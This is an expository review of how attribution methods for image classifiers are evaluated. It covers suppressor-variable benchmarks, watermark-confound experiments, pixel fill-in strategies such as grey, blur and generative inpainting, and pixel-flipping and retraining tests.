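Stefan Haufe's group in Berlin has built a series of benchmarks around suppressors, such as the white wall that helps a model cancel the evening light on a car door. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) start from the rule that a method may mark a feature as important only if the feature on its own is statistically dependent on the label. A suppressor fails this condition even if the best possible model needs it.

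Their images have 8 × 8 pixels and follow the formula

$$x = \lambda_1\, a\, y + \lambda_2\, d\, \rho + \lambda_3\, \eta$$

Here y is the label, −1 or 1, and a is the signal pattern, with blobs in the upper left and lower left corners. The random number ρ is unrelated to the label and sets the strength of the distractor pattern d, which has blobs in the upper left and upper right. The last term is noise that is correlated between pixels. So ρ is a hidden common cause of the two upper corners. A good classifier uses the upper right corner to subtract the distractor from the upper left. Any importance a method assigns to the right half of the image counts as a false positive.

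Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They graded the attribution maps by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets a higher absolute score than a randomly chosen other pixel. Guessing gives 0.5. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost always right, but LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, and permutation importance stayed at about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, did moderately well. Wilming and colleagues had turned on SHAP's option for correlated features, but it didn't solve the problem. Permutation importance and LRP gave the lower left corner, which contains only signal, much less importance than the upper right, which contains only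 distractor.

The best methods came close to a perfect AUROC. One of them, the linear activation pattern, is the covariance score that Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms the difference between methods algebraically for two features: several popular methods can't give the suppressor a score of zero when the features are correlated, while the pattern method and a few others give it exactly zero.

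The winning methods have an advantage, though, because in linear data covariance measures almost the same thing as the rule that defines the right answer. For a single image, the two best neural-network methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, produced maps that barely resembled the image they were supposed to explain. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the statistics of the whole training set dominate these maps. A method can therefore do well on this benchmark without revealing much about a particular prediction.

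### Shapes on rough and smooth backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the approach to problems that a linear model can't solve. For each problem they generated 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels that contain T-shaped or L-shaped figures made of four blocks:

- In the linear task, one class has a T near the top left and the other an L near the bottom right.
- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes, but they scale the background instead of adding to it.
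- In the rigid task, the shape can be anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes. In one class both shapes brighten the background or both darken it, and in the other class one brightens it and one darkens it.

The background was either independent noise in every pixel, the same kind of noise after blurring, or a photograph. The blur had a standard deviation of 10 pixels, which implies a correlation of exp(−q²/400) between pixels a distance q apart. That is 0.998 for adjacent pixels, 0.78 at ten pixels and 0.37 at twenty. The noise in a background pixel next to a shape is therefore almost the same as the noise under the shape's edge, which makes that pixel a suppressor.

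Models appear to use this, judging by their accuracy. In the linear task with independent noise, logistic regression reached 89.7% accuracy when the shape had a weight α of 0.03 in the image. With blurred noise, it reached 100% at a lower weight of 0.02.

Clark and colleagues ran sixteen attribution methods on three types of model: logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They measured the share of a map's total importance that lies on the shapes. In the linear task, the two shapes cover an eighth of the image, or slightly more with their softened edges, so a uniform map would score about 0.13. They also measured how far the importance would have to move to turn the map into the true shapes.

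In most cases, the maps were worse and more variable with blurred noise than with independent noise. The paper's main text shows this in boxplots but doesn't give the average drop. The difference was clearest in the rigid task, when measured by the share of importance that fell on the shape. With blurred backgrounds, a simple edge filter that never uses the model beat nearly all the attribution methods in the rigid and XOR tasks.

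Clark and colleagues attribute the drop to suppressors. That is plausible, but the two backgrounds differ in another way as well. They chose the weight of the shapes separately for each background so that the models would be at least 80% accurate:

| Task | Weight of the shapes, independent noise | Weight of the shapes, blurred noise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 | 0.04 |
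| Rigid | 0.575 | 0.375 |
| XOR | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In three of the four tasks, the shapes were fainter on the blurred background, which could make the maps worse for reasons unrelated to suppressors. The XOR task is the fairest comparison because the shapes had the same weight on both backgrounds and all the models were at least 99.9% accurate on each. Clark and colleagues mention fixing the weight across all backgrounds as an alternative design.

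The edge filter succeeds because blurred noise hardly changes from one pixel to the next, so the outline of a shape is the sharpest edge in the image. Real photographs, however, are full of edges that have nothing to do with the label.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reuses these images and adds brain scans with artificial lesions. The lesions are less regular in shape, and the backgrounds contain real anatomy. But an artificial lesion can stand out from the tissue around it, as the shapes do from blurred noise. A method that only highlights whatever stands out would then look accurate.

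### Watermarks with and without a link to the label

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tried to separate what stands out from what a model has learned. They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and stamped a translucent watermark on some of them, always at the top. It covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels. They made three versions of the dataset:

- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark.
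- In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats have it.
- In the third version, no image has it.

The difference between the two watermarked versions is nearly the difference between a hidden common cause of pixels and a confounder. In both versions, the stamp brightens nearly two thousand pixels together. But it is linked to the label only in the confounded version, as would happen if one photographer used a watermark and mostly photographed dogs.

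Clark and colleagues trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The next table shows their AUROC, which here is the percentage chance that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat.

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
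| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The drop from 92.3 to 79.0 shows that the networks in the first row learned to use the watermark. The networks in the second row had just as many watermarks in their training data but learned not to rely on them. If attribution scores reflect which features are informative, the watermark should score much higher in the first row than in the second.

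To check this, Clark and colleagues ran each test image, with and without the watermark, through the networks. They divided the average absolute score of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. Without the watermark, this ratio was about 1. With it, the ratio was about 2, whichever version the network had trained on. The next table shows the percentage of the variation in the ratio that each factor explains.

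| Method | Watermark present or absent, all networks | Confounded or balanced training | Balanced training or no watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 | 33 |
| Integrated gradients | 64 | 2 | 13 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 | 13 |
| LRP-ε | 67 | 3 | 10 |
| LRP-αβ | 54 | 3 | 17 |

The ratio was slightly higher after confounded training than after balanced training, but a person couldn't have told from a single map which training a network had received. This matters because engineers use such maps to detect confounded training. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a photographer's watermark in an LRP map for a horse classifier, which became a well-known success story. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that LRP would have highlighted the watermark even if it had been equally common in every class.

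Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mainly on how much a structure stands out, and are largely independent of the model. I think the claim about independence is less well supported. The ratio was highest for the networks trained without watermarks, but watermarks did affect the output of these networks. Their AUROC on balanced images fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when the test images contained watermarks. Some of the importance assigned to the watermark may therefore be correct for these networks. Comparing each score with the change in output when the watermark is added would help to settle this. Clark and colleagues also say that they can't completely dismiss the influence of information and novelty.

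They also repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The images contain the same information, and the new networks were about as accurate. But for gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it. The same happened with integrated gradients for the networks trained with watermarks. Only deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance.

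Integrated gradients behaves this way because it multiplies an average slope by the pixel's distance from a baseline value, usually zero. With an average slope of 1, a bright pixel of 0.9 scores 0.9 and a dark pixel of 0.1 scores 0.1. After the inversion, zero means white, so the bright pixel is close to the baseline and the sizes of the scores swap. The watermark's contrast with its surroundings hasn't changed, so "standing out" here partly means differing from an arbitrary reference colour.

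A related experiment changed the lightness of whole images, much as a light source affects every pixel at once. It used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the confounded version, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter and brightened a quarter of each class. Networks trained on the confounded version had an AUROC of 96.8 on similar images but only 64.3 on balanced ones, so they relied heavily on lightness.

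Clark and colleagues then measured the share of importance that each method gave to the lightness channel, as opposed to hue and saturation. Four of the five methods gave it more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, whichever version the network had trained on. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in both dark and bright images, but only for networks trained on the confounded version, as we would want from a method that detects a learned clue.

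### Conditioning on a neighbour

*MCIR* deals with shared information by scoring each feature only for the information it adds beyond its neighbours. It divides what the feature adds about the model's output, once its neighbours are known, by what the feature and its neighbours together provide about that output. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for an exact copy of a neighbour.

We can calculate the score for the two pixels on the car door and the model x₁x₂. Each pixel scores 0.62 if the two are independent, 0.35 with the 82% match rate, and 0 if they are identical. The model is the same in all three cases, so the differences come from how strongly the hidden paint links the pixels.

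*MCIR* models a shared cause as X₁ = aL + E₁ and X₂ = aL + E₂, and notes that conditioning on X₁ does not recover the hidden L. For example, if a is 1 and L, E₁ and E₂ all have variance 1, knowing X₁ only reduces the variance of L from 1 to ½, so X₂ still provides new information about L.

This can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose L also causes a third feature X₃ in the same way, and the model outputs X₃. The correlation between X₂ and X₃ is ½, and after conditioning on X₁ it is still ⅓. If we condition only on X₁, the unused feature X₂ scores 0.29. If we also condition on X₃, it scores 0. The score therefore depends on choosing the right neighbours, and in a photograph thousands of pixels can share a cause.

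### Is it wrong to score a suppressor?

A suppressor's non-zero score can accurately describe the model, as can the score of the wall beside the car. On this view, the poor results of LIME and SHAP in the linear benchmark reflect a disagreement about definitions, not a failure of the methods. Wilming and colleagues accept the distinction behind this objection. They define one set of features that influence the model and another set related to the label, and their example suppressor belongs only to the first.

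They reply that people usually read a highlighted feature as related to the label. Suppose the normal level of a blood marker differs between men and women, although the disease it indicates is equally common in both. A good model uses sex to correct the marker. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may conclude that one sex is more prone to the disease. In *Feature salience*, Clark and colleagues add that it would be a mistake to "repair" a network that uses a watermark only to cancel its effect on the picture, and that attribution scores alone can't distinguish this network from one that uses the watermark as a clue.

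The group also criticizes a common test of attribution methods, in which researchers remove the highest-scoring features and measure how much accuracy the model loses. Removing a suppressor reduces accuracy, so methods that highlight suppressors do well on this test.

I find the reply convincing as a warning to readers of attribution maps, but it doesn't show that the methods compute the wrong thing. The methods identify what the output depends on, while the readers in these examples want to know what is related to the label. As a practical remedy, Clark and colleagues mention combining the model with a separate statistical test of each feature against the label. If the model uses a feature that has no relation to the label by itself, that feature is probably a suppressor.

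This remedy fails in the XOR task. In each class, the T is brighter than the background in half of the images and darker in the other half, and the same is true of the L. Each pixel on its own is therefore independent of the label, so no pixel would be important under the rule from the linear benchmark. Clark and colleagues nevertheless count all pixels of both shapes as important, and say that this agrees with the earlier rule. It doesn't, although elsewhere they also accept features as important if they have linked them to the label by construction.

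This is more than a slip, because such a test can't distinguish a pixel of the T from a suppressor. Both are useless alone but useful in combination with other pixels. To call one important and the other not, we have to know that the shapes determine the class and the background doesn't. That information is in the program that generated the images, but not in a collection of photographs. *Feature salience* nearly concedes this in arguing that finding shortcuts or causes requires knowledge of the features' causal roles, which current attribution methods can't provide.

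### Known data, unknown networks

The linear benchmark shows by counterexample that a feature with a high LIME score need not be related to the label. But it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in practice, because the distractor's strength and location were design choices.

Knowing how the data were generated also doesn't tell us which features a trained network uses. Clark and colleagues note in *XAI-TRIS* that a model may use only some of a shape's pixels and still classify it correctly, and they chose measures that penalize a method less for missing pixels in the shape than for highlighting pixels outside it. The same problem made the sequence test hard to interpret, since all three numbers were informative but the network could do without any one of them. Wilming and colleagues avoided most of this uncertainty by using linear models, whose weights anyone can read, but attribution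 methods are least necessary for such models.

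## Experiments on trained image classifiers

Nobody knows exactly which pixels in an ordinary photograph should receive attribution, whereas the designers of a synthetic benchmark know this for their images. But researchers can keep the classifier and photograph fixed, change only how they remove pixels, and compare the scores. Any difference then comes from the fill-in, meaning whatever replaces the removed pixels. Most of these experiments use publicly available classifiers and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

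### Predicting a patch from its frame

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, ran an early experiment of this kind. Their method is prediction difference analysis, the relative of occlusion that uses conditional sampling. It builds on work from 2008 by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who scored a feature by how much a class probability changes when the feature becomes unknown. The score is the weight of evidence:

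$$\mathrm{WE}_i = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})}{1 - p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})}$$

Here p(c | x) is the classifier's probability for class c, and p(c | x_∖i) is its average probability when sampled values replace feature i. A positive score means the feature supports the class, and a negative score means the feature counts against it. Because the formula compares odds, a fall from 0.99 to 0.9 scores 3.46, slightly more than the 3.17 for a fall from 0.9 to 0.5. To keep the odds finite, Zintgraf and colleagues first replace every probability p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training images and K is the number of classes.

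The 2008 method used marginal sampling, which is a poor approximation for images. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a red pixel in a clear blue sky, which is very unlikely however common red is elsewhere. Zintgraf and colleagues improve on marginal sampling by conditioning on the surrounding pixels. A pixel depends most strongly on a small neighbourhood, so they use only a few of these pixels instead of the whole photograph. They can also fit a single model and use it everywhere, because this dependence doesn't change with the pixel's position.

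For a typical map, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a patch of 10 × 10 pixels and a patch of 14 × 14 around it. The difference between them is a frame two pixels wide.
2. Draw ten replacements for the inner patch from a multivariate normal distribution, given the pixels in the frame.
3. Run the classifier on all ten altered photographs, average the probability of the class, and compute the weight of evidence.
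4. Credit this number to every pixel in the inner patch, and repeat for every position of the patch.
5. Divide each pixel's total by the number of patches that covered it.

A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 46,225 patch positions, so one map takes more than 460,000 runs of the classifier. The three networks in the experiment needed 20, 30 and 70 minutes per photograph. In the 2016 version, the means and covariances of the normal distribution came from about 25,000 ImageNet patches. This distribution reproduces the correlations between pixels, but not the sharp edges of objects or the hidden multipliers that make contrast vary from place to place.

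For comparison, Zintgraf and colleagues also used marginal sampling, copying the patch from the same position in other photographs. They show both maps for images of an ostrich and a saxophone, which GoogLeNet had classified correctly. The scores were more concentrated around the object with conditional sampling. In the saxophone image, marginal sampling gave a lot of importance to pixels that are very easy to predict from their neighbours.

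Zintgraf and colleagues treat this as a fault of marginal sampling, but whether it is one depends on the question being asked. As they point out, a pixel scores highly under conditional sampling only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. A smooth stretch of brass could be essential to the classifier and still score close to zero, because the pixels around each patch are also brass and make the patch easy to predict.

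The evidence is also thin. The 2017 paper directly compares conditional with marginal sampling on two selected photographs, without measurements. An appendix shows maps for 34 randomly chosen photographs, but compares conditional sampling with gradients, not with marginal sampling. The 2016 version compares the two kinds of sampling on a few more photographs and reports that conditional sampling generally gives sharper maps.

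Zintgraf and colleagues had removed whole patches because they expected a network to be insensitive to a single pixel, and were surprised that removing one pixel had a measurable effect on the prediction. In the 2016 version, the highest-scoring single pixels traced the outlines of objects, while the gradient maps concentrated on the objects themselves. The fill-in probably explains part of the outline pattern, because a pixel in a smooth area gets a replacement almost identical to itself, whereas a pixel on an edge is hard to predict and may change a lot. To find out how much of the outline comes from the classifier, one could map how much each pixel changes on average when it is replaced, without running the classifier.

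The second observation about neighbourhoods does not hold for aligned images. In aligned brain scans, for example, the value of a point depends on where in the brain it lies. When Zintgraf and colleagues explained a classifier that separates brain scans of HIV patients from those of healthy people, they therefore divided the scan into a grid of 20 × 20 × 20 cells and conditioned on a point's cell as well as its neighbourhood. This made the maps slightly easier to interpret.

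### Why grey squares look like jigsaw puzzles

Simple fill-ins such as grey or blur can add evidence that was not in the original image. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) includes a photograph that a classifier labels "freight car" with probability 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car lowers this to 0.391. Grey segments over much of the background lower it to 0.003, although the car is still there.

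Agarwal and Nguyen found that greying out parts of photographs skewed a classifier's predictions towards a few classes. They were studying LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on copies of a photograph with random segments greyed out. They made 500 such copies of each of 200 photographs, and the classifier assigned about 20.5% of these 100,000 images to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). Three classes would have received 0.3% of the images if all classes had been predicted equally often. When a generative model painted over the same kind of segments instead, the predictions were spread almost evenly across the classes.

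In 2022, Jain and colleagues named this problem missingness bias. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) describes it as the fill-in triggering particular classes, such as "checkerboard", whatever the photograph shows. It harms attribution in at least two ways. If nearly every grey version of a photograph has a probability close to zero, LIME has little to fit, and its map changes with the random seed. A sliding grey patch also lowers the probability where there is no object. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a patch of 53 × 53 pixels across 1,000 photographs and found that, outside the object's bounding box, the probability changed by an average of 0.09 with grey and 0.04 with painted content. The grey patch therefore produced a halo of importance around the object.

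The bias depends on the classifier as well as on the fill-in, so it cannot be predicted from the filled-in images alone. Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, one of which had been trained on much more heavily altered images. When they replaced segments of the same photographs with the average colour, the ordinary version quickly lost confidence in the original class. The other remained confident even when a large part of the photograph was missing, so it had apparently learned to ignore uniform patches.

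Vision transformers offer another way to remove parts of an image. They cut a photograph into patches and process these as a list, so a researcher can leave patches off the list instead of filling them in. A standard convolutional network doesn't have this option because it needs a value at every position. Jain and colleagues used a vision transformer to show the effects of different ways of removing patches.

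### Painting over the gap

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) replaced the normal distribution with a generative network trained to complete photographs. Its method, FIDO, searches for a small set of original pixels that keeps the class score high when the generative network fills in the rest. It learns a separate probability of keeping each pixel, and these probabilities form the attribution map.

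They compared six fill-ins. Three ignore the surroundings: the average colour, a blurred copy and random colours. The other three use them: the average of nearby pixels, a variational autoencoder and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produced the most realistic pictures. They then graded the maps on 50,000 photographs by localization error and a saliency metric, where lower is better for both. Localization error is the share of photographs in which a box around the highlighted pixels doesn't match a box that people drew around the object. For the saliency metric, they cropped each photograph to the highlighted box, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier on it. The metric is the logarithm of the box's share of the photograph minus the logarithm of the class probability, so it is lower for small boxes that the classifier still recognizes.

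| Fill-in in FIDO | Localization error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The GAN is the best of the six by one measure and the worst by the other. A centred box covering half of each photograph has a localization error of only 46.9%. Chang and colleagues reply that a classifier can use context, such as the net around a fish, so a good map need not match a box around the fish. That is fair, but it also means that a good localization result can't count in a method's favour.

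Two further tests favoured generative fill-ins. Chang and colleagues hid random pixels in 1,000 photographs, assuming that scattered gaps should leave the object recognizable. The correct class kept a higher probability with the autoencoder and the GAN than with the other four fill-ins. The researchers also removed pixels from 1,533 photographs in the order of importance given by each fill-in's map. Following the GAN's maps reduced the class score with the fewest removals, but the same GAN filled the gaps in this test, which may have helped it. The other two fill-ins that use the surrounding pixels lacked this advantage, but their maps still did better than those from fill-ins that ignore the surroundings.

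Agarwal and Nguyen added the same GAN, which they call DeepFill, to LIME, the sliding patch and a third existing method, which they call MP2. MP2 searches for the smallest region whose blurring reduces the class probability to chance. They tested the methods on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes. The deletion score in the next table is the average class probability as the highest-scoring pixels are set to zero group by group, so a lower score is better.

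| Method | Localization error, original → generative | Deletion score on ImageNet | Deletion score on Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% → 38.95% | 0.200 → 0.177 | 0.256 → 0.194 |
| LIME | 28.05% → 26.55% | 0.136 → 0.117 | 0.192 → 0.158 |
| MP2 | 24.4% → 24.03% | 0.153 → 0.131 | 0.198 → 0.187 |

All nine comparisons favour the generative version. The deletion scores are the more convincing evidence, because that test fills the gaps with zeros, which gives no advantage to maps made with generated content. The localization gains are small, about seven photographs in 2,000 for MP2. Even with the generative model, the sliding patch localizes objects about as well as a box around the entire photograph, for which the paper gives an error of 39.7% in one place and 38.56% in another.

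Agarwal and Nguyen also tested FIDO with its GAN and measured a localization error of 27.9%, less than half the 57.0% that Chang and colleagues reported. Agarwal and Nguyen chose the threshold for drawing the box separately for each method and used only correctly classified photographs, which may account for much of the gap. Comparing localization errors across papers would therefore be unwise.

### When the fill-in puts the evidence back

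A fill-in can show what an object contributed only if it gets rid of the object. Agarwal and Nguyen took 1,000 photographs of birds, cut out each bird along its outline, filled the hole in four ways, and measured how often a classifier still gave the correct species.

| What replaced the bird | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| Nothing, original photograph | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
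| Painted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

A blurred bird is still partly recognizable. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire photographs, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32. Greying out a bird leaves its silhouette visible. They state that blurred or greyed-out birds are three times as recognizable as painted-over ones, but this is true only of blur, and the ratio for grey is 1.5. Noise lowered the accuracy most, although that may be because it pushes the classifier towards other classes. The 8.9% for painted background isn't necessarily a failure either, since a lake is evidence for a duck.

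Some users of LIME fill each segment with its own average colour, which can preserve evidence that the fill is meant to hide. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight colouring strategies and finds that this one hides less from the classifier than a single colour for all segments. The problem gets worse as the segments get smaller, because a small segment is nearly uniform and filling it with its average colour barely changes it.

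Generative models create the opposite difficulty when the gap is smaller than the object. DeepFill fills in the part of the freight car that the grey patch covered, just as conditional sampling restores the tail light in the nine-pixel example. The class probability then falls less, so the covered part gets a low score even if the classifier relies on it.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the generative model limits their results, and they expect better models to improve them. A better model would make the altered images more realistic, but Zintgraf and colleagues had already noted that it would also lower the scores of predictable pixels even further. In the limit, a model that always reproduced the original photograph would make every altered image perfectly realistic and every score zero.

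A generative model can also add evidence that was never in the photograph. When Agarwal and Nguyen gave DeepFill only the bird and used it to fill in the background, the generated background contained feathers and beaks. FIDO uses its generative model in a similar way, keeping a few important pixels and generating the rest. Agarwal and Nguyen recommend removing the object and extending the background instead, because DeepFill was trained to do that. They attribute MP2's better results to this choice.

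Diffusion models, which create pictures by removing noise step by step, have the same problem. Blücher and colleagues observe that whatever such a model generates will belong to some class and so push the classifier towards it. Averaging over several fill-ins reduces the influence of each one, but the computation grows in proportion to their number. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises a similar objection to generated images that show what would have to change for a classifier to give a different diagnosis. Such an image may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generative model's assumptions about images, or side effects of the search, and it is hard to tell which. The paper therefore builds its images from the classifier's explanations, without a generative model. It prioritises closeness to the original over realism, which brings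 back the risk of off-support inputs.

An experiment by Blücher and colleagues partly answers the objection. They removed segments from photographs given to a vision transformer in two ways, either painting over them with a diffusion model or leaving their patches out of the input. The probability of the original class fell almost equally fast, and the network's internal activity was also similar. They call this very unexpected, since the two procedures have nothing in common. If the diffusion model had regularly supplied evidence that the transformer could not get from the remaining patches, the probability should have stayed higher with painted segments. However, these results are averages, and in single photographs the diffusion model could restore evidence in one place and invent contrary evidence in another.

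Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021) instead regard low scores for predictable features as a sign of reliability, because no feature gets credit merely for being correlated with another. In simulations with correlated features, they found that the scores from *PredDiff*, a revised form of prediction difference analysis, tend to zero as the correlation becomes perfect, whereas Shapley values divide the credit evenly. But as with the model f = x₂, the pixel that the model uses also loses nearly all its credit.

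Their method can recover some of this by scoring pairs. The joint effect of two features is the change from removing both, minus the changes from removing each alone. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two independent on-off features is on, and 0 otherwise. Each feature is on half the time, and both are on now. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to an average of ¾, so the joint effect is ¼. With 50 segments there are 1,225 pairs. For images of handwritten digits, the paper examines only the pairs that contain the highest-scoring segment. An object that spans ten segments would require larger groups, and the number of groups soon becomes unmanageable.

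### Shapley values with realistic images

Supporters of conditional sampling, including Frye and colleagues, want to calculate Shapley values from realistic images only. Keeping the images realistic is much harder here than in prediction difference analysis, which scores one segment out of 25 by filling it in and keeping the other 24. A Shapley value also needs the output at the start of each order, when nearly everything is missing. The generative model must then invent most of the photograph from one or two segments, which can produce results like the feathers in the scenery. In *PredDiff*, Blücher and colleagues consider this task very challenging and conclude that in practice Shapley values still rely on unrealistic inputs to some degree.

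Filling hidden regions with realistic content can also give credit to pixels that don't affect the classifier's output, as conditional Shapley values can for simple formulas. Suppose a generative model often fills a gap surrounded by sky with an aeroplane. Revealing the sky then raises the average probability of "aeroplane", so the sky gets credit even if the classifier doesn't use it.

With 25 segments, there are about 33.6 million subsets to fill in, so researchers sample some of them. Even sampling is practical only with fast fill-ins, and in their 2024 paper Blücher and colleagues calculated Shapley values only with those. One was a classical algorithm from the image library cv2 that extends the surrounding pixels into the gap. Shapley values calculated with it scored 0.47, against 0.40 for those based on the average colour, on a scale where random attributions score 0. But the test itself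 also filled gaps with cv2, and Blücher and colleagues found that Shapley values do best when they share the test's fill-in. The higher score therefore isn't clear evidence that realistic images make Shapley values more accurate.

### Grading a map by deleting its best pixels

Many papers recommend an attribution method because it does well on the pixel-flipping test. As *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes it, the tester removes pixels from a photograph, starting with those the attribution map ranks highest, and records the classifier's output after each step. A steep fall counts as a sign of a good map. The test has the same weakness as the methods it evaluates, because someone must choose what replaces the removed pixels.

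In the review's own comparison on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the output initially fell fastest for integrated gradients as pixels were removed, but the curve later levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, small changes that mislead a network but that a person would hardly notice. It reports that occlusion and LRP did not encounter them. A steep initial drop in output can therefore mean that a map highlights pixels whose removal confuses the network rather than pixels that contain the evidence.

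*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls unrealistic inputs one of the most fatal flaws of pixel flipping. To demonstrate the problem, the paper includes random noise among the attribution methods it compares. Removing random pixels leaves holes all over the picture, which can lower the classifier's output even though each pixel contains little information that its neighbours don't. Both the isolation of the remaining pixels and the loss of information contribute to this fall, and the pixel-flipping curve doesn't separate their effects.

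Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019 to deal with unrealistic inputs. The tester deletes the highest-ranked pixels from all images, including the training images, and trains a new classifier on what is left, so that images with deleted pixels resemble its training data. If the new classifier is much less accurate than the original, the deleted pixels must have contained information that the rest of the image lacks.

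With hidden common causes, this can fail to reward a correct map. Take the car door with two pixels, each of which shows the colour of the paint 90% of the time. A classifier predicts the colour from pixel 1 and ignores pixel 2, and a map correctly gives all the importance to pixel 1. The accuracy after deleting pixel 1 depends entirely on what the tester does next:

| Treatment of pixel 1 | Accuracy |
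|---|---|
| Not deleted | 90% |
| Marginal sampling, from another photograph | 50% |
| Conditional sampling, a random draw given pixel 2 | 76% |
| The most likely value given pixel 2 | 90% |
| Left blank, with a new classifier trained on pixel 2 | 90% |

Retraining shows that the data contain a second copy of the clue. The original classifier doesn't use that copy, so the result is weak evidence about whether the attribution map explains that classifier.

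A further problem is that holes have shapes, and the shapes can give away the class. Imagine a useless map that always marks the top left corner for cats and the top right corner for dogs. Delete those corners, and a new classifier can tell cats from dogs by the position of the hole alone. Let Y be the class, M the position and shape of the hole, and X_kept the remaining pixels. The information available to the new classifier is

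$$I(Y; X_{\text{kept}}, M) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; X_{\text{kept}} \mid M)$$

and only the second term concerns the pixels. Accuracy can stay high after the deletion of important pixels because the first term makes up for the loss.

ROAD, a test from the University of Tübingen, instead tries to hide the deleted area by estimating each deleted pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours. Each deleted pixel gives one equation, and the tester solves the equations together because a pixel's neighbours may also be missing. In a single row with three missing pixels between the values 0.2 and 1.0, the solution is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The filled area blends into its surroundings, so its shape is harder to recognize. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, which introduced ROAD, also points out that existing tests produce conflicting rankings and can take too much computation.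 ROAR, for example, requires a new classifier for every combination of attribution method and share of deleted pixels.

The shape of a hole can also matter without retraining. Blücher and colleagues compared square patches with segments that follow the outlines of objects. With three simple fill-ins, classifiers' confidence in the original class fell less when the holes followed the outlines. The researchers relate this to the same leak, since a grey area in the shape of a dog still suggests a dog. Fill-ins that use the surroundings did worse with such segments, because a plausible object-shaped piece is harder to paint into a photograph than a plausible square.

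Researchers have begun to use diffusion models for these tests too. *IBO* (2024) uses one to fill the gaps in microscope images of tissue, on the grounds that ordinary occlusion produces unrealistic images and therefore inaccurate evaluations.

### Forty versions of one test

To find out how much the fill-in affects the results of pixel flipping, Blücher and colleagues ran the test in 40 setups on the same 100 ImageNet photographs. The setups combined five fill-ins, four numbers of segments from 25 to 5,000, and the two versions of ResNet-50. The fill-ins were the average colour, content from a random training photograph, a colour from the same photograph, cv2 and a diffusion model. In each setup they removed the segments once from most to least important, where a good map makes the output fall quickly, and once in the opposite order, where it should fall slowly.

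Removing the most important segments first produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods, and removing the least important first produced 23. Three widely used methods illustrate the problem:

| Rank | Random training photograph, most important first | Random training photograph, least important first | Diffusion model, most important first | Diffusion model, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
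| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Gradient | Gradient | LRP |
| 3 | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Gradient |

Integrated gradients rank first or last depending on the version. Blücher and colleagues note that someone who wanted to promote a particular method could choose the version that ranks it first.

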